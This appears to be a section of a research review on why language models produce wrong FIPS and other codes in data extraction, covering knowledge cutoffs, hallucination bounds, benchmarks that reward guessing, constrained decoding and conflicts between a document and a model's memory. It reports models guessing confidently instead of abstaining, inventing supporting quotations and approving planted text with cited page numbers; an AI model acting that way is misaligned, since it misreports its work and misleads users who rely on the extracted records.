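A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Without a search tool, a model can't supply a code that an agency introduced after that date. People can easily allow for this with populations, which they expect to change, but they tend to think of codes as permanent.

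Connecticut shows how a recalled value can be wrong. The state abolished its county governments in 1960, but its eight counties continued to appear in federal statistics. In 2022 the U.S. Census Bureau agreed to replace them with nine planning regions, which are groups of towns that cooperate on matters such as transport. If the flood had been in the city of Hartford, the old answer for the county field would be Hartford County (code 09003), and the new one would be the Capitol Planning Region (code 09110).

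The correct code depends on the table the user wants to join. The 2020 census results use the counties, but the Bureau's yearly American Community Survey has used the planning regions since its 2022 edition. The code 09003 has no matching row in the newer table. The date of the news report also matters, since 09003 was the only right answer for a flood in 2015. A prompt that asks for "the county FIPS code" doesn't specify the table or the date.

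A program also cannot convert the old codes to the new ones with a list of pairs, because the boundaries differ. Bridgeport and Stamford were both in Fairfield County (09001), but Bridgeport is now in the Greater Bridgeport region (09120) and Stamford is in the Western Connecticut region (09190). The conversion requires the town's name, so a record that keeps only the county code cannot be updated.

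A model with a cutoff after 2022 may still give the old code, because 09003 appears in decades of tables and 09110 in only a few years of them. Applying the rule that assigns odd numbers in alphabetical order also produces the old codes, from Fairfield (001) to Windham (015), whereas the new ones go up in tens from 110. Open models failed almost completely on ICD-11 years after its adoption, which suggests that models can take a long time to learn a new scheme.

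Strong recent models do produce outdated codes, such as the retired SNOMED CT codes that Born and colleagues found in 2026. High scores on general knowledge don't rule this out, because many benchmarks leave out facts that change over time. Calderon and colleagues, for example, did so deliberately, so GPT-5's near-complete coverage of their questions doesn't show whether its codes are current.

### Further from well-known subjects

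Benchmarks also cover only the questions people chose to include. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory to see what a model would produce when it also generated the subjects. It began with an article on Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who ran wartime research. The links in each article became the subjects of further articles, until there were about a million.

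The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 of these articles and found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. Another model, GPT-4.1 nano, split each of the 567 matching articles into up to ten claims and checked them against the Wikipedia page. It judged that the page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for the remaining 30.5%.

The share of supported claims fell with distance from the starting point, Vannevar Bush, from 84.6% for articles two links away to 56.0% for those six links away. Contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below, while unsettled claims rose from 14.4% to 43.0%. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, the researchers checked claims against 133 reputable websites. Where these sites had usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%.

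Saeed and Razniewski read this as a gap in the evidence and conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the data don't establish that. Between 68.4% and about 99% of the claims about the subjects in Wikipedia are true, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true. False claims about obscure subjects are also less likely to be contradicted, since fewer people have written about those subjects.

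Some unsettled claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski's second *LLMPEDIA* paper (2026), which presents the encyclopedia's website, gives the example of an article on a yearly conference of language researchers. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims and left six open, and other websites then supported five of those six. The paper describes other unsettled claims as either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations, with too little evidence to distinguish between them.

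Another reason the low rate of contradicted claims is not a good guide to extraction is that GPT-5-mini could leave out a date or number when it wrote an article. An extraction form has fixed fields, and a field for a FIPS code calls for five particular digits, however rarely the model has seen them.

### Working out an answer instead of recalling it

Exposure matters much less when the model can work out the value from a pattern. When Mallen and colleagues asked models which country something was in, accuracy was high and no lower for unpopular subjects. The models could apparently guess the country from the name, as a reader might guess that a village called Saint-Martin-le-Vieux is in France.

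A more recent study of race and ethnicity, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), gave Gemini 3.0 Flash only each voter's full name and county. The model's answer matched the voter's self-reported race for 83.8% of a sample in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. The usual statistical method, which combines census tables of names with the racial make-up of the neighborhood, matched about 78% in both states.

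Voter files are public in some states, so the model might have memorized these people's records. In one of Dasanaike's several tests of this, accuracy was 81.8% on 400 North Carolina voters who first registered in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and 84.5% on 400 who had registered by 2010. With samples of this size, the 2.7-point gap could easily be chance.

Dasanaike also made up voters by shuffling first names and surnames within each racial group. Gemini did slightly better on the invented names than on real ones, with 84.5% against 82.0% in North Carolina and 84.2% against 83.2% in Florida. The shuffling may explain the small improvement, because some real people have a first name and a surname that are both uninformative, and shuffling tends to pair each of these with a more informative name.

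Rare surnames were no harder than common ones. Gemini got 82.6% right for the most common surnames and 86.5% for those missing from the census list, which leaves out names with fewer than 100 holders. By contrast, recalled codes are wrong most often when the code is rare.

None of these tests excludes every form of memory. Information about a person who registered to vote in 2025 may have been on the web for years, and the model must have learned somewhere which names are common in which groups. But it can apply that general knowledge to a person it has never come across, whereas it cannot use general knowledge to infer a county's code. An invented county such as "Travis County, Ohio", made by shuffling county and state names, has no code to infer.

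When a model infers a value instead of recalling it, how strongly the clue points to the answer predicts whether the model is right. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names are much like those of other sects. In extraction, "Richmond" alone is likewise a weak clue to the state, however often the model has seen the name.

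### Questions to ask about a new field

Nobody has combined these predictors into a formula that works for every kind of field. Someone who plans to add one can still get a rough idea of the likely errors by asking:

- How often does text on the web put this value next to this name? For Travis County's code, the answer is probably thousands of times. Loving County, Texas, which had 64 residents in 2020, has the code 48301 and far fewer pages that mention it.
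- How much of the value follows from the name? For the code of a Texas county, only part of it does.
- Does text usually give the name before the value? News and reference articles do when they include the code at all, but many official tables don't.
- Can the value change? Travis County has kept its code, but its population estimate changes every year.
- Would a near miss do? For the coordinates it usually would, but for the code it wouldn't.

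For the flood in Travis County, the answers suggest that a large current model will probably get the code right, give coordinates close enough for most maps, and give a population a year or more out of date. If the flood were in Loving County, the code would be much more likely to be wrong. For Hartford, the model could recall other facts about the city correctly and still give a code that no longer matches the user's table.

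## Why does a model give a wrong code instead of leaving the field empty?

A model that has not learned the code for Loving County will often write five digits instead of leaving the field empty. One reason is that pretraining teaches a model to produce text like its training text. Tables of counties have a code in every row, so a model that imitates them writes a code too.

### Facts that appear only once

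*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum rate of errors this pressure should cause by comparing writing with judging whether a given statement is valid. If half the statements to be judged are valid and half are random errors, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

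For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they proved a lower limit on the errors of a base model, which is a model that has had pretraining and no further training:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The limit holds with probability at least 99%.

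Suppose a model trains on a billion statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. The two middle terms are then about 0.005 each, so a well-calibrated base model should get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the term containing N is 0.90, and the formula gives no useful lower limit.

The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others never appear there, though the model may reproduce the ones that appear once perfectly well. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about a fifth. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the proof builds on it.

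The limit applies only if each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. The training text must also contain no false statements, though these would presumably raise the error rate. Finally, the questions must come up as often as they did in training. If a form asks about every county equally often, obscure counties come up far more than they do in ordinary text, so the model's error rate could be well above the limit.

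The remaining condition is a small δ, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as fairly likely and their total probability in the training text. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training text usually gives answers. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

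Gene Ontology codes fit these conditions fairly well. County codes don't, because a model can use their alphabetical order to narrow down the answer.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a similar limit but did not deal with prompts or with "I don't know" as an answer. The newer proof allows for both, and its limit holds even if the training text contains many honest admissions of ignorance. Adding more of them would therefore not be enough to stop a base model from guessing.

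The limit can't account for every wrong code. Chatbots became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet most publications appear in many places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, suggests that chatbots may invent references because a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database does. Some wrong codes may have the same cause, since Calderon and colleagues found that strong models fail to recall many facts they have encoded.

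### When a guess pays

Developers could teach a base model to leave a field empty by training it further, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage empty answers.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is never worse than a blank. For example, a model that has learned only where the T's fall in the list of Texas counties has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the code for Travis, so a guess earns 0.1 points on average.

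Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The average score for answering becomes

p − L(1 − p)

The average score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when p exceeds some threshold t, the test should therefore set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points and the average score is 10p − 9. The one-in-ten guess then loses 8 points on average. An answer with a 90% chance of being right averages zero, and one with a 95% chance averages half a point.

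Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards or companies' announcements. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table also includes the results when they told GPT-5-mini never to abstain.

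| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 of those were right, so it had mostly been leaving blank the questions it would have got wrong.

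### Are the tests to blame?

The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that tests are the reason models guess. OpenAI's online summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Any influence would have to come through developers, who choose training data, methods and models partly by test scores.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of rewards more directly by giving models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. So rewards can change how much a model guesses, though this doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from leaderboards.

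Some researchers think that a certain amount of hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, and that tests add to it by rewarding guessing. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. But people use language models because they can do much more than such a program. A model that tries to answer every question it can will sometimes answer one it should have left alone, so in practice the disagreement is about how often this happens.

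Web search may also reduce guessing, because it lets a model look up the code. But when a search finds nothing, a guess still has a better expected score on the test than a blank.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong county code might be harmless in a rough map but expensive in an insurance claim. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. They admit that ordinary users rarely specify a threshold, but someone writing an extraction prompt could easily do so, because the same sentence would work for thousands of documents.

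The *Nature* version tested whether models respond to such a sentence. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered many questions on which their chances were too low to justify the risk. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank.

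As a possible remedy, the researchers also had the same models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The table shows the results, as percentages of all questions, when the question didn't mention a penalty.

| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
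| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

### Familiar names with unfamiliar codes

A model also needs some internal signal that it lacks an answer. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues described patterns in a model's hidden states, called features, that distinguish known names from unknown ones. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuits inside its models described a default refusal that a familiar name switches off.

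This arrangement can fail when a model has learned a name well but not its code, as may happen with "tremor" and its rarely written phenotype code. If the familiar word switches off the refusal, the model writes a code even though it hasn't learned the right one. On this account, a familiar name with a rarely written code is particularly risky, while a completely unknown name should be safer because it leaves the refusal on.

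In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers even when it has signs that it shouldn't. They gave ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer, which is similar to an extraction task where the text doesn't cover a field.

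Just before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a score. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens into those that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", and all the rest. They then calculated

margin = best score among answering tokens − best score among abstaining tokens

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the margin's sign matched what the model did next.

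The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of those questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Researchers traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Parts in the earlier layers make the model increasingly likely to answer. Parts in later layers shift it back toward abstaining, but often too weakly to change the outcome. Even multiplying the output of these later parts by 1,000 barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. A small separate program that read the activity of all these parts made better decisions than the model, by 12.2 percentage points.

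None of these questions asked for an official code, and the models are small by current standards. Still, the results suggest that a model may give a wrong code even though part of its network favoured leaving the field empty.

### When the form requires a code

An extraction form can leave the model no way to abstain. A schema formally describes the fields in a record, the type of value each field takes and whether it is required. Many systems enforce the schema with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

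Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reading about Loving County gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90. It gives 48301, the right code, 0.04, and 48303, the code for Lubbock County, 0.03. All other five-digit codes share the last 0.03. If the schema accepts only five digits, the program blocks "unknown" and scales up the rest:

- 48301: 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40
- 48303: 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30
- all other codes: 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30

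(Real programs do this one token at a time, but the effect is similar.) The model now has to write a code, and 60% of the probability is on wrong codes. The finished record doesn't show that "unknown" had a probability of 0.90.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the answer. Andreozzi and colleagues, who used it for their disaster records, warn that a record can match the schema without being supported by the document. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about JSON and has people check the extracted values against the source documents.

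Instructions about format can have a similar effect without any blocking. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply in the form DD-MM if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Some prompts tell the model how to fill a required field that has no answer. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, tells models to use the schema's default value if there is one. If the schema has a fixed list of allowed values, the model should give the first. For ordinary text it should write "#" characters, or, if the pattern forbids those, the shortest valid string, using characters such as "A" or "0". It may write null, the JSON word for no value, only where the schema allows it.

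Under these rules, a FIPS field that requires five digits would get 00000, an invented code that is easy to catch. A field that lists all the Texas codes in order would get the first one, 48001, which is the code for Anderson County. If many records lacked a county, Anderson County would seem to have unusually many floods.

### Fields that the text can't fill

Letting the model leave the field empty is an obvious improvement, but models differ in how readily they do so. The open models in Stillman and Kruspe's test could answer "not available" and almost never did. GPT-5 did better on the disaster reports. Andreozzi and colleagues treated 46 documents as containing no disaster event, and GPT-5 returned an event for 11 of them (24%). The conventional program that matched names to a place list returned one for 19 (41%). GPT-5's true error rate may be a little lower, because the human annotators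 were unsure about four of the 46.

Directly instructing a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can help a lot. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of this on older OpenAI models. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered without evidence, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered without it 6% of the time. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

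Whether a model fills in a code from memory can depend on what the prompt allows as evidence. Under the instruction "do not invent data", a model could still supply a code it has memorized, since that code is arguably not invented. Under an instruction to use only the text, a model that complies will leave out 48453 for Travis County even if it has memorized the code. A user who wants recalled codes needs an instruction between these two, such as to give a code only when the model is at least 90% confident in it.

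A system can also require a quotation for every value. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) did this with case summaries for sarcoma, a kind of cancer. For each of 53 questions, the model had to give an answer with a supporting passage or report that the summary didn't contain one. A program searched the summary for the passage and sent failed answers back, allowing up to three attempts. It logged repeated failures separately, so a user could distinguish extraction errors from facts missing from the summary.

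This design is sensible for copied values, but it can't check a recalled code, because a model could quote "Travis County" to support any code.

Extraction benchmarks have started to give credit for empty fields, but the credit depends on the answer key. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, a model earns credit for returning null only if the key leaves that field blank. If the key has a value, null scores the same as a wrong value. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than returning null whenever the guess is more likely to match the key than the key is to be blank. If the key has a FIPS code in every row, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

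An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (February 2026), counts omissions, where the model loses a value, separately from hallucinations, where it supplies a value for a blank field. Separate counts give users a better basis for choosing a model, since omissions leave gaps in a database and hallucinations put false data into it.

### How often current models guess

The strongest models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they abstain when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark released in October 2026, tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

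Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published scores mean it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong, with no full answer for the remaining third or so.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the board. For Claude Fable 5.1 it works out at about 69%, which means that when the model didn't produce the right answer, it usually produced a wrong one.

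Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score between 15 and 20 points per 100 questions for the same answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130. Fable 5.1 might have declined to answer more often if the prompt had mentioned such a penalty. If a person will check every code anyway, Fable 5.1's extra correct answers could outweigh its errors.

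Models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing scores across the two versions understates the gain.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can hold relatively few facts, so it can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly every time it doesn't know. If asked to fill in a column of codes, it would leave most of the column empty.

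These rates also depend on the model being allowed to decline to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon makes few errors largely because it leaves many questions without a full answer. A schema that requires five digits would force it to guess at those questions too. When GPT-5-mini had to guess at the SimpleQA questions it had left blank, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right.

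## When the text and the model's memory disagree, which one reaches the output?

A model can also write a wrong value from memory when the text contains the right one, or enough clues to work it out. The GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments*, a blog series from a group that monitors world news, illustrates this with the sentence "He went to school in Paris, just south of Chicago." A reader concludes that this Paris is in Illinois. But "Paris" in training text usually means the capital of France, so a model tends to answer France unless the surrounding words outweigh that association.

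The GDELT Project tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a similar case. Champaign is a city in Illinois, and Ohio has a Champaign County. In each prompt, GDELT asked the model to list the places in a short text as JSON, with coordinates, an explanation and a supporting snippet. The text always included "He went to school in Champaign."

| Clue | Its position | Where GPT-4 put Champaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Illinois |
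| The school was near Plumwood, which is in Ohio | Same sentence | Illinois, three times out of three |
| He spent his entire life in Ohio | Before | Illinois |
| He was born and died in Ohio and never left the state | Before | Ohio |
| He was born and died in Ohio and never left the state | After | Illinois |
| He never left Ohio in his life | Before | Illinois |

When the testers followed up the last text by asking which state Champaign was in, GPT-4 correctly reasoned that it was in Ohio. It had the knowledge it needed but had filled in the form with the more famous place. In a FIPS field, the same mistake would replace 39021, the code for Champaign County, Ohio, with 17019, the code for Champaign County, Illinois.

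The test had only a few runs and was a little unfair, because people rarely call a county just "Champaign". But according to the GDELT Project, 40% of places in the United States share their name with another place in the country.

Later systems have done better by giving the model less to do. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) cites one in which a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B rewrote each place name in an unambiguous form, such as "Paris, Illinois, United States", and a geocoding service then looked it up. The system placed 90% of the names in one collection within 161 km of the correct location, and 98% of those in WikToR, a set of Wikipedia articles about places with shared names. An error within that limit is small enough to tell the two Champaigns apart, but often too large to identify the county.

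Dropping the gazetteer works less well. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) tested five text encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. Matching passages to places by similarity alone often led to enormous errors. Narrowing the search with the gazetteer's hierarchy helped find the right region but did little to help find the exact place.

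### Planting a false fact

Researchers call a disagreement between the prompt and the model's weights a knowledge conflict, and they usually study it by creating one. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which applies the method to computer code, describes the steps. The experimenter asks a question without a document, supplies a document that contradicts the model's answer, and asks again. The experimenter then counts how often the new answer matches the first answer, the document or neither, regardless of which is true.

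An influential early version came from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

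Here pₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model still gave the original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gave the substitute. If 100 altered passages produced 20 original answers, 60 substitutes and 20 other answers, the ratio would be 20/80, or 25%.

Their main model was Google's T5, which they trained to answer questions from passages. It rarely gave the substitute answer for more than half of the altered passages. It gave the original answer for up to 20% of them when trained on one set of questions, and up to 75% when trained on another. Many answers matched neither, and the ratio excludes them.

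Training was part of the cause, because T5 learned to rely less on passages if the ones it trained on often lacked the answer. Adding altered passages to the training set cut the ratio on familiar questions from 27.1% to 1.9% and raised accuracy on unaltered news questions from 21.4% to 25.8%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a ratio below 3.6% on one set of questions for a model trained to read many passages at once.

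A low ratio can mean that the model set its memory aside and read the text carefully, or that it never had the fact in memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio can't distinguish between these cases.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured errors in both directions on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's error 60.8% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it kept its error only 4.1% of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%. By 2024, models answering this kind of question copied a document's mistake much more often than they ignored a correct document.

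The test contained far more false documents than a model would be given in ordinary work. With correct documents, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1%, so following the document is a sensible default.

### What shifts the balance

Recent models follow a plain false statement even more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false statement about each of 450 facts, mostly about films and books, and then asked about that fact. In a second test, the models first answered from memory and then received a message saying that a new source disagreed. A third test used 100 of the facts and a prompt that told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

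| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, little-known facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

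The models could answer only 40–62% of these questions without help, so in many of the "conflicts" they may not have known the fact that the text contradicted. This made little difference for GPT-5.5. In a version of the test where the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when that answer had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong. Llama, by contrast, followed the false sentence for 83% of the facts it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

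Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's false answer essentially every time. This suits values copied from the document, but the same instruction rules out codes recalled from memory, so a form with both kinds of field needs separate instructions for each. Jeripity Venkata gave one instruction per question, so it isn't clear how well models would apply each of two instructions to the right field.

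Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used longer passages and varied the task. When a model only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, a contradiction with its memory made little difference. When it had to work out the answer from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory, even when told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2, which they added in a later revision, scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its memory.

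Jeripity Venkata's false sentences stated the answer outright, which probably explains why the document-only instruction worked so well there. In extraction, a model will normally copy "Champaign" correctly, but memory is more likely to interfere when the model has to infer the state, because that requires knowledge from outside the sentence.

Models also tend to follow the text more often when its claim is plausible. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with passages that supported its answer, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

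Memory offers little protection against misprints in official codes, since a model that hasn't firmly learned Travis County's code is likely to copy a misprint such as 48451.

Researchers disagree about which remembered facts are hardest for a document to override. In Jeripity Venkata's data, models were more likely to keep their remembered answer when the subject was popular. The number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of how settled the facts are, did not predict this. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which facts that change or are open to dispute were the hardest to override, and popularity was a weaker predictor. The two sets of questions differ, since a film's director doesn't change, while the second set deliberately included facts that do.

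If the second result carries over to extraction, population is a risky field. A new report may contain a newer figure than the model's training text, yet the model may still output the older one. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also suggests this risk. In a small test with altered tables, models replaced country populations with remembered values more persistently than they replaced other values.

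In two studies, larger models tended to rely on memory more. Longpre and colleagues found this for T5, whose ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same tendency in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for Poland's capital. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and giving the remembered answer was 0.53. This is partly because small models had less to remember. Several couldn't name the author of a single book in the test.

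Size is still a poor predictor of how any particular model will behave. Further training after pretraining made the Ministral Instruct models about 21 points more likely to give the remembered answer, and made Qwen3 models about 13 points less likely. Changing the question to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" moved the result by as much as 95 points for one model. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Someone choosing a model for extraction would learn more from testing it with the actual prompt and documents than from its size.

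### Why neither source should always win

Suppose a reporter swaps two digits and writes "Travis County (FIPS 48435)", which is the code for Sutton County, about 150 miles to the west. Someone mapping floods wants the model to output the correct code, 48453, while someone auditing the newspaper's data wants 48435 because they are looking for errors. The prompt has to specify which code to return, or provide one field for the code as printed and another for the corrected code.

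Silent correction is particularly harmful in records that people keep as evidence. If a nurse wrote down ten times the intended dose, a model that corrects the number removes the sign that something went wrong. Corrections can also introduce errors. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that language models asked to correct speech transcripts without hearing the audio damaged some that were already right. The usual average error rate hides this damage.

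Always following the document is also risky, because anyone who can edit a web page can plant a false value in it. Sun and colleagues argue against always favoring either the document or the model's memory, and say the balance should depend on the task.

They also found that memory can distort the checking of extracted values. When GPT-4o graded answers against a reference, its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. The tested model repeated this, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A language model that checks a record against a document could likewise reject a faithful copy of a mistake.

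### Finding out where a value came from

The simplest method is to ask for supporting quotations and search the document for them, as Andreozzi and colleagues did. This catches invented quotations, such as one GPT-4 produced in a GDELT Project run on the Plumwood sentence. The model left out Plumwood, listed Columbus instead, and gave "near Columbus" as its snippet, though Columbus did not appear in the text.

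Checking that a quotation appears in the source doesn't show that it supports the extracted value. GPT-4 supported "Illinois" by quoting the sentence about going to school in Champaign, which doesn't mention a state. References without a quotation are even weaker evidence. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted four random pieces of text in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model caught one and approved the other three, citing page numbers as the source for two of them.

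Changing the document and rerunning the extraction gives better evidence, because it tests whether the output depends on the text. Suppose the original article contains "Travis County (FIPS 48453)" and the model returns 48453.

| Change to the article | New output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the code with 48451 | 48451 | The model copies the code |
| Replace the code with 48451 | 48453 | Memory overrides the text |
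| Delete the code | Blank | The model needs the text to give the code |
| Delete the code | 48453 | The model can recall the code, but may have copied it the first time |

Deletion therefore tests what the model can do without the passage, while replacement tests whether its output follows the passage or its memory. Either test can mislead if the code also appears elsewhere in the article or if the rest of the text reveals the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) guards against this by removing or blurring only the key information, leaving the rest nearly unchanged, and having people check the result.

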